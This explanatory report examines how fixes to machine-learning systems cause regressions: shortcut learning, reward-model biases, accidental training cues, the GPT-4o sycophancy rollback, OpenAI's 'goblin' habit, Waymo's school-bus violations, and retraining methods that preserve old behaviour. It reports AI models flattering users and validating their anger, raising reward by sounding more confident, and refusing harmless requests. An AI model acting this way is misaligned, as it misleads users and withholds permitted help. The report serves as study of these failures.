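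To measure how much models rely on watermarks, Li and colleagues made ImageNet-W, a copy of the validation set with a transparent watermark across every photograph. The watermark repeats the Chinese word for "shortcut". ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and it labelled a watermarked goldfish a carton. Its accuracy on actual cartons rose by 40 points, because the watermark led it to the correct label. Across the models tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. Even CLIP models, which learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images, did 12 to 16 points better on cartons with the watermark. One of their training datasets also contains watermarked cartons.

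The evidence that fixes bring out another shortcut is weaker here than on UrbanCars. Training on images with altered textures, for example, increased the watermark's benefit on cartons from 30 to 36 points, but the validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so the difference is three photographs. Over all classes, the accuracy lost to the watermark rose only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. None of the models is newer than 2022, and the larger ones generally lost less accuracy than ResNet-50, so the problem may be milder in current image models.

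### Separate output layers for known shortcuts

Li and colleagues propose a method called Last Layer Ensemble, which works as follows:

1. For each known shortcut, the team chooses an edit that disrupts it, such as replacing the background or adding a watermark.
2. One shared network turns the original and edited images into features.
3. The team trains a separate output layer for each kind of edit, and one for the original images.
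4. Another output layer learns to recognise which kind of edit an image resembles.
5. For a new image, the system combines the answers of the separate layers and gives more weight to those trained on similar images.

The separate layers are useful because edits can work against each other. For example, changing an image's texture can make its watermark stand out more.

On UrbanCars, the method reduced the loss to 2.1 points for a wrong background, 2.7 for a wrong object and 5.9 for both, with 96.7% accuracy on the usual mix. On ImageNet, it cut the loss due to watermarks from 25.4 to 6.2 points without increasing any of the other measured losses. Most of that reduction depended on the weighting in step 5, as the loss was 17.8 points with a plain average of the separate layers.

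The main limitation is that the team must already know the shortcuts and have an edit for each. The UrbanCars edits swapped backgrounds and objects between urban and country cars, which created the same unusual combinations that the test measures. A general penalty on the weights can't replace this knowledge. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports that a common penalty, L1, put all the weight on the shortcut in an artificial dataset. L1 favours few inputs, and the shortcut alone provided similar information to two legitimate inputs together.

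Alavi tried to find the shortcuts automatically, using AI models to compare the network's mistakes with its most confident correct answers, propose differences in context, and test whether changing them affected the network's score. On UrbanCars, this correctly identified both the background and the object as shortcuts. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 20.0% to 94.1% when the system could choose from a library that already contained the right edits, and to 72.0% when an image generator had to make them. On a hair-colour task with celebrity portraits, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below the 44.8% from standard training.

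Finding the shortcut was easier than editing it out. On the tasks where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background. Edits that change too much are also harmful. In a test with bird photographs, Alavi randomised the backgrounds but let 5% of the edits swap the bird for one of the other class without changing the label. Accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, because the network learned to rely on a watermark more than on the bird.

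### Shorter answers with less doubt

Similar problems arise when training chatbots. Developers often train a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. Reward models tend to favour long answers, so developers may subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested such a penalty on a small Llama model. The answers became shorter as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both effects.

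Lamparth and colleagues explain this as displacement. When training could no longer raise the score by making answers longer, it did so by making them sound more confident. A simpler explanation is that expressions of doubt add words, so a length penalty removes them directly. Either way, a team that checked only the length of the answers would have counted the fix as a success. None of 30 published studies on correcting such biases reported the evidence needed to tell whether the method had removed a bias or replaced it with another. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training the chatbot on the corrected reward and then measuring several properties of its new answers, including some that the fix did not target.

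Correcting a bias can also overshoot and create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer and a correct one, and the correct answer was either concise (about 170 words) or wordy (about 480). An older model chose the correct answer more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, chose the wrong answer more often when the correct one was wordy.

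### Accidental cues in training data

Post-training turns a language model trained on general text into an assistant. Developers combine many datasets for it, each built to teach a particular behaviour, such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that these datasets also contain accidental cues, such as unusual vocabulary or formatting, and that models use the cues to choose a behaviour.

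When asked whether 5+8=13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Its answers depended more on the wording of the question than on the arithmetic. In 20 tries of each wording, Haiku always rejected "Is 2+5=7?" and "Does 2+5=7?" but never rejected "2+5=7?" or "Isn't 2+5=7?".

Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF to find such failures. Given a description of a failure, it writes prompts with various features, uses another model to score the answers, and then writes more prompts with the features that led to the worst answers. The table gives the percentage of 75 final results that showed each failure:

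| Failure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Needless mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Unjustified contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
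| Needless refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

These percentages are not failure rates in ordinary use, because a search with typical settings goes through tens of thousands of prompts and keeps the 75 that produced the worst answers. A figure of 100% for needless refusals means that the search found 75 of them, not that GPT-5.1 refuses every harmless request. Still, the failures weren't flukes, since most kinds recurred in tens of percent of the answers when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts and tried them again. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts, the standing instructions that Claude receives in its consumer apps, greatly reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them.

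Most of these developers don't publish their training data, so the cause of Haiku's mistake is unknown. Tülu 3's data is public, so Murray and colleagues could trace several of its failures to their source. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with code nobody asked for. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its training data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Another failure came from a corrective dataset of about 11,000 examples, which teaches the model to disagree with users when they are wrong. About 250 of these examples reject false claims about inventions, as in a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 also learned to reject true claims in the same form, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

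Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of these examples. Removing the rejections of false claims made the models reject true claims less often, and so did adding examples that answer questions about true inventions. Every version still rejected more than 90% of false claims. This is strong evidence that the data caused the failure, although the 250 examples were not the only cause, since removing the rest of the 11,000 also lowered the rate of false rejections. The results support adding hard negatives, in this case true claims phrased like the false ones, but this requires knowing which cue the model relies on.

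Further training did not reliably remove the cues' effects. After learning from these datasets, Tülu 3 went through two more stages of training, including reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The influence of the cues that Murray and colleagues tracked through these stages sometimes grew and sometimes shrank, but generally did not disappear. The cues also affected the versions with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, though less consistently than the version with 8 billion.

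### When one failure spreads to others

Training on narrow data can also change behaviour with no obvious connection to it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built ten datasets of 1,000 examples, each designed to teach a language model one kind of failure in one subject. In one, the assistant praises flawed business plans, and in another it refuses harmless questions about history. After fine-tuning, they tested for 16 kinds of failure, with 200 multiple-choice questions for each. They counted an increase in failures only if it was statistically significant and clearly larger than the changes after fine-tuning on harmless facts, which controls for ordinary drift.

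In GPT-4.1, each dataset had its strongest effect on the failure it was meant to teach, but it also caused others. Because Chen and colleagues wrote these datasets to cause failures, we can't tell from this result how often a well-meant correction would cause other failures. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from its behavior in open conversation.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether an AI could predict such effects by reading the data before training. Each forecast estimated the risk that a given failure would get worse when a given model was trained on a given dataset. The score was how often a case that did get worse had received a higher risk than one that didn't, where 0.5 is chance. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when asked directly. A system scored 0.80 by combining an AI's reading of the dataset with how often each failure had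 appeared in earlier experiments and how prone the model already was to it. A team could use such forecasts to decide which behaviours to test after a patch, including some that the new data never mentions.

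## What do documented cases in deployed systems show?

Most of the evidence so far comes from experiments, in which researchers choose the fix and count what it breaks. Companies rarely publish such counts for products in use. OpenAI has explained two faults in ChatGPT in some detail, and US safety agencies have published records of a third case, in which Waymo's driverless cars passed stopped school buses.

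### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reports that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

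OpenAI wanted the update to improve the model's default personality, rather than to fix one known failure. The update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several others that score the model's answers during training. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

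Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The total reward depends on the weights:

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

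If two changes each move 0.2 of the weight to user ratings, the honest answer still scores higher after either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher after both. Not all of OpenAI's changes shifted weight to user ratings, and OpenAI did not report results from training with each change left out in turn, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets before release. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to do well on the same kind of rating, so a model that had learned to please its raters would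 do well on the A/B test too.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and the company released the update because the numbers looked good. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers this decision the biggest mistake. OpenAI also had a written standard to test against. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

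By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the sycophancy the update had added, along with any improvements the update had made.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to publish known limitations. These steps are sensible, but OpenAI announced them within days of the rollback, too early for any evidence that they work.

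This case fits regression best of the three patterns because the update weakened a restraint from earlier training. A regression set would have caught the problem only if it included conversations likely to elicit flattery, such as a user asking for praise of a bad plan.

### How one personality spread goblins

The second case is much less serious, but OpenAI investigated its cause more thoroughly. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how several generations of the company's models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

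After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" asked for the word to be included. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed.

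The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where it was concentrated. Users could choose an optional personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, that is about 78 times as many mentions as in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78

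The playful prompt could explain part of this. OpenAI also looked for a cause in training, using its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Nobody intended this, so it resembles the accidental cues that Murray and colleagues found in training data.

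A third of the mentions came from responses without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Interference through shared weights would explain this well. If training raised the raw score of "goblin" by the same amount in both settings, the probability of such a rare word would grow by about the same factor.

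According to OpenAI, a habit can also spread through training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as fine-tuning examples, so a habit rewarded in one round of training can enter the data for the next. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. OpenAI has good evidence that the habit spread, but it did not report a training run without the Nerdy reward, which would show how much of the habit came from that reward.

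To remove the cause, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, took the reward signal out of training and filtered out training data with creature words. Retiring the personality immediately reduced mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The other two changes could only help models trained later, and GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

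For GPT-5.5, OpenAI therefore added a line to Codex's developer prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the line in full and calls it a workaround. It forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". A prompt rule like this is a simple kind of separate handling, because it doesn't change the weights. The habit is still in the model, and users who want to see it can start Codex without the line, using a command OpenAI published.

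The broad wording makes sense, since users might still have seen mentions of raccoons if the ban had covered only goblins. But a broad rule can also block legitimate uses. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for other overused creatures, it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

It is unclear whether later models still needed the line. OpenAI published its account in April 2026 and has since released more models, including those in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*. If removing the reward and filtering the data worked, a model trained entirely after those changes should mention goblins about as rarely as models did before GPT-5.1, even without the line in its prompt. Without a measurement of how often such a model mentions them, we know that OpenAI removed a likely cause, but not whether that was enough.

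The goblins' original spread was a regression, although it came from training for a new feature rather than from a patch. Their return in GPT-5.5 was a recurrence, because retiring the personality removed only one of the ways they reached users.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and must not pass it until the signals end. Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly broke this rule in the autumn of 2025. Waymo gave its explanation in a recall filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

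According to the filing, the cars already had features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A new software release then changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

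| Date in 2025 | Event in Waymo's filing |
|---|---|
| 20 August | Release with the new prediction method, in wide use from mid-September |
| 22 September | First known case, which Waymo found through its own monitoring |
| October | Engineers identify the cause while studying a rise in such cases |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to fix it outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
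| 2 December | Waymo decides to file a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

After the fix, the software no longer prioritises moving out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus with active signals. The same release included other improvements related to school buses, which the filing does not describe. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

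By this account, the August release caused a regression because a change to one component made an older, unchanged component harmful. This is a good example of what Sculley and colleagues meant by "Changing Anything Changes Everything". However, the filing does not mention a neural network. The prediction method may well be one, but two pieces of hand-written code could conflict in the same way.

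Violations continued after the fix, although some of the evidence people cite for this is weak. On 20 November, the Austin school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo about 19 violations since the start of the school year. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) notes that five came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said that software updates were in place. In one of the five, a car passed a school bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school transport hours.

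Waymo was installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars in those five cases may not have had it yet. The December news report *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* dates all five cases after 17 November, but the district's letter counts them from 5 November.

The recall date can mislead too. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and planned a recall for it (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka, 2025). Waymo filed the recall about two weeks later, but every affected car already had the new software, so the recall did not change how the cars drove. Only violations after 17 November count against the fix.

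Austin school officials pointed to at least three violations after the fix, The Washington Times (2025) reported. By the time federal accident investigators opened a case on 23 January 2026, the district had documented 23 violations in total (Education Week, 2026). Four of those came in the nine weeks after the district's letter, or about 0.4 a week, compared with the 1.5 a week the district had calculated in November. School holidays account for part of the drop and the numbers are small, but they are consistent with a fix that worked in some situations and not in others.

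The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one of the later cases in detail in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus. It then sent a message asking a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

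The November fix programmed the cars to stay stopped for a bus with active signals, but it could not prevent a violation once a person had told the car that the signals were not active. The violation was the same as in the autumn but apparently had a different cause. In March 2026 the NTSB was still investigating the probable cause.

Waymo gave another explanation for an incident in Atlanta that led NHTSA to open its first investigation in October 2025. *Feds ask Waymo* reports that the company said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and the car could not see the lights or the stop sign. Waymo issued a software update after that incident too.

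Waymo's cars may have had a wider problem recognising the signals. A school district police official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that Waymo collected data on Austin's school buses in December, apparently so that its cars would recognise them better. Waymo told FOX 7 Austin, in *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, that the data collection covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that it had seen "material improvement" since its software update. The record does not show whether Waymo retrained a network on this data or, if it did, what changed.

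NHTSA returned to the case in November 2026 with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report. The violations therefore continued after the fix, but they may not have become more frequent. The August release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when the installation ended, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even if they had become much rarer.

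The number of incidents would help show whether the fixes worked, but NHTSA's filing marks the totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. If that is right, a later change may have worked where the November fix did not, or drivers and cameras may have caught fewer cases.

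The cars went on passing stopped buses after a fix meant to prevent it. The violation was the same, but the incidents may have had several different causes. NHTSA's query is supposed to determine what caused the later ones.

### Why these accounts give no failure rate

Case reports can reveal causes that an experiment on a single network would miss. For example, none of the repair experiments described so far had a remote assistant who could give the wrong answer, or a release test that relied on the same user ratings as training. A team can use such cases to check its own process, even if they are rare.

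To estimate how often updates cause such damage, we would need to know how many updates companies made and what each one broke. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o and published a detailed explanation of one failure. It has not published the negative flips for the other four, and a less obvious regression may have gone unnoticed, so we can't conclude that the failure rate is one in five.

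Companies also choose which failures to explain. Users had complained about both the flattery and the goblins before OpenAI published its accounts, and a company has little reason to write about damage that nobody outside has seen. The published cases are therefore probably more dramatic than the typical regression, and probably far fewer than the regressions that occur.

This problem is smaller for cars because manufacturers are legally required to disclose safety defects. But Waymo wrote the technical explanation in its own recall filing, and the public cannot see the data behind it. A useful estimate would require companies to report every update over a fixed period, including the uneventful ones. For each update, they would need to report how many predictions flipped on a stable test set, and how many flip when the model is retrained without the change.

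## How can retraining be constrained so that old cases survive?

Fine-tuning on photographs of cyclists at night lowers the loss on those photographs, but that loss doesn't measure whether the network still detects pedestrians with umbrellas. A team that wants to keep the old answers has to constrain the retraining. It can mix old examples into the training data, penalise changes to important weights, train the new network to agree with the old one, or average the two networks' weights. Any of these constraints can also limit the repair, because the network still uses one set of weights for everything.

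### Replaying old examples

Replay adds the loss on old examples to the loss on new ones:

total loss = (1 − ρ) × loss on new examples + ρ × loss on replayed examples

Here ρ (rho) is the replayed share of the training steps. The old cases now contribute their own gradient, which opposes weight changes that would worsen the model's performance on them. But to train on as many new examples as before, the team needs 1 ÷ (1 − ρ) times as many steps, so a replay share of one half doubles the computation.

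Many teams also lack the old data, because the developer of their base model never released it. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a partial substitute, used when fine-tuning the open language model Nemotron 3 Super. It combines some of Nemotron's public training data with answers written by the unmodified model. These answers demonstrate the behaviour the team wants to keep, and the team can choose prompts for the skills it most wants to protect.

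Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replay can help a model learn a new task, although engineers usually see it as a burden they accept to keep old skills. They trained small language models on general web text and then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens (word fragments) of instructions, mathematics or code. Mixing web text into the fine-tuning lowered the loss on fresh examples of the new subject. Without replay, the models would have needed 1.87 times as much data to do equally well on instructions, 1.49 times as much on mathematics and 1.09 times as much on code. With Llama 3 models of 8 billion weights, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%.

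The benefit disappeared when the model had already seen three quarters of the new material during its original training. A fix for a rare failure is therefore a good candidate for replay. But Kotha and Liang measured only the new task, so their result is evidence against the worry that replay slows down a fix, not a measure of how many old answers it preserves. In the experiment by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, replay still left 417 features broken.

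### Penalties on important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't need the old examples during the new training. It needs them once beforehand, to estimate how much each weight matters:

total loss = loss on new examples + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ Fᵢ × (wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

The importance Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the correct answer's log-probability with respect to weight i, measured on the old data. A large Fᵢ acts like a stiff spring holding weight i near its old value, while unimportant weights can move freely. The constant λ (lambda) scales the stiffness of all the springs.

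EWC works best when the fix can use weights that the old answers don't need. The earlier model with three cases and two weights has no such weights, because case B depends on one and case C on the other. A penalty strong enough to protect both cases also prevents the fix for A. EWC also treats each weight separately, although damage depends on the combined effect of many weights.

### Learning from the old model

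Distillation constrains the outputs and leaves the weights free to move. A second term in the loss penalises disagreement with the old model:

total loss = loss on correct answers + λ × KL(old model, new model)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It adds up p × log(p ÷ q) over all possible answers, where p is the old model's probability for an answer and q is the new model's. It is zero when the two sets are identical. Because plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, Yan and colleagues gave more weight to examples the old model had got right.

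*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) adapts distillation to language-model updates. Many companies train a small adapter, a set of added weights for one task, on top of someone else's base model. When the base model changes, they have to train a new adapter, and the new model then fails on some cases the old one got right. MUSCLE continues training the new adapter on the task. It trains the adapter to match the new model's probabilities where the adapter predicts the correct next token, and the old model's where it doesn't.

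On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, an ordinary update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 had an NFR of 10.27%. MUSCLE reduced this by about 40%, to 6.10%, but it also raised accuracy from 72.9% to 79.5%. The relative NFR, which adjusts for accuracy, fell by about a fifth, from 52% to 41%.

MUSCLE helped less when the new model was much better than the old one. The update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 raised HellaSwag accuracy by eight points, and there MUSCLE slightly increased the NFR, from 3.09% to 3.33%. On school mathematics, Phi 1 answered only 3.4% of questions correctly, so its successor had little to gain from imitating it, and MUSCLE lowered the successor's accuracy by three points.

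*FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar idea to preference training, in which a chatbot learns from pairs of better and worse answers. One version checks whether training has made the better answer less likely than it was under the old model and, if so, adds a term that raises its probability again. After ordinary preference training on summaries, GPT-4 Turbo judged the new model's answer worse than the old one in 48.2% of cases. Plain distillation reduced this to 34.1% and FlipGuard to 23.1%. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, FlipGuard reduced the share only from 32.2% to 28.3%, and the new model's answer also won less often (44.1% instead of 50.0%). These comparisons rely on one AI judge's preferences, which are a less reliable measure than answers that are simply right or wrong.

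### Averaging old and new weights

A team can also train the new network first and then move it part of the way back:

averaged weights = α × old weights + (1 − α) × new weights

Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, compared this with EWC and distillation. Their main test was a classifier that sorts requests to a virtual assistant into 60 categories. The old version had learned from 1,000 examples, and the update added 500. All the methods trained on the old and new examples together. The accuracy identity gives these approximate counts for 4,000 test requests, of which the old version got 728 wrong:

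| Method | Fixed | Broken | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the original pretrained model again | 196 | 132 | 83.4% |
| Continue training the old classifier | 168 | 112 | 83.2% |
| Continue with EWC | 124 | 64 | 83.3% |
| Continue with distillation | 128 | 60 | 83.5% |
| Continue, then average with the old weights | 120 | 56 | 83.4% |
| Average 16 new classifiers, then average with the old weights | 96 | 28 | 83.5% |

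Averaging reduced the broken requests from 132 to 56 without lowering accuracy, but it also reduced the repairs from 196 to 120. Some of the lost repairs were probably churn, and losing those does little harm. A team trying to fix a particular failure should still check that it stays fixed after averaging.

Averaging takes less compute than EWC, which nearly doubled the training time and needed a new training run for each value of λ, whereas a team can adjust α after training. But the new network has to start from the old one. When Schumann and colleagues started from the pretrained model instead, the new network ended up three times as far from the old weights, and averages of the two networks were much less accurate. Averaging also brought no benefit over fine-tuning from scratch when the update added a fourth category to a news classifier.

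In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tried to restore a lost skill by copying selected layers from one version of a model into another. In one test, this raised Phi-3.5's score from 8 to 13 out of 50 mathematics questions. The evidence is weak because the test had so few questions and the researchers picked the best of five layer counts afterwards.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

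Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on answers from another source. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning damages old skills much less than supervised fine-tuning does. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for each method. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly the same, but supervised fine-tuning could not reach similar scores on the new task without losing old skills.

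They studied the cause in a small network that reads handwritten digits, where any even digit counts as a correct answer when the image shows an even digit. Suppose the network sees a 4 and gives 50% to "4", 20% to "8" and 30% to "5". Reinforcement learning removes the "5" and keeps the ratio of the other two, so "4" gets about 71% and "8" about 29%. Supervised fine-tuning might use "2" as the label, which is equally correct but which the network would not have answered.

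The KL divergence between the old and new models, measured on the new task, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The change in the weights, even when scaled by importance as in EWC, accounted for only 58% in the small network. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning with the correct labels closest to the network's own answers, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers used in training.

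Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantially less forgetting when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. Using only answers from the original model was not enough to get this reduction.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, replied that much of the reported forgetting came from the choice of training settings. On a tool-use task, they reduced the learning rate and the number of examples per step. This lowered the new-task score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points on old skills. They also repeated the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting after supervised fine-tuning. With gentler settings, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement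 learning on the new task and lost almost nothing elsewhere.

This is a strong objection to comparisons that tune only for the new task. It is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings, although its range may have missed the gentlest ones. Joshi and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning in only one setting. Their main comparison was with self-distillation, in which the model writes its own answer and learns from a copy of itself that can see the example answer. Careful tuning closed the gap between these two methods on science questions, where supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on old skills, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. It did not close the gap on questions from the US bar exam, where supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost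 5.4.

Other results from 2026 also suggest that the training method alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points on general skills, far more than in the tuned runs. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting when the example answers came from a model similar to the one in training. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that long reinforcement learning runs also overwrote skills the model already had, even with a fixed set of prompts, because the changing model changed which prompts it learned from. Replaying the model's earlier successful answers could reduce this forgetting.

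Reinforcement learning is probably the safer default when a program can score the answers, but a team still has to test old skills to choose good settings. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign in the training loss and in how far the weights moved, but neither differed noticeably between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. A few tests may be enough, though, since three tests of old skills led to the same choice of settings as all nine.

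### Overwriting a single fact

Direct weight editing tries to avoid the problem by calculating one small change instead of training. Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, ROME, in 2022. To make a language model answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, it works roughly like this:

1. Locate the fact. The researchers add noise to the words "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer answers "Paris". They then restore the model's internal values one place at a time and note which ones bring the answer back. These were mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject.
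2. Choose a layer there and treat its weight matrix W as a lookup table. The list of numbers k that represents the Eiffel Tower is the key, and the layer's output W × k is the value. Find a new value v that makes the model answer "Rome".
3. Change W so that the key k gives the value v, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

new W = W + (v − W k) (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ ÷ (kᵀ C⁻¹ k)

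The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text, so that the change affects them less. Without C, this is the smallest-change rule from the three-case example. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

Locality tests check whether an edit changed facts it should have left alone. After the Eiffel Tower edit, for example, a tester may ask the model where other Paris landmarks are. This catches damage to closely related facts, but there are too many unrelated facts to check them all. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the first step, locating where a fact seems to be stored, helps little in choosing the best layer to edit.

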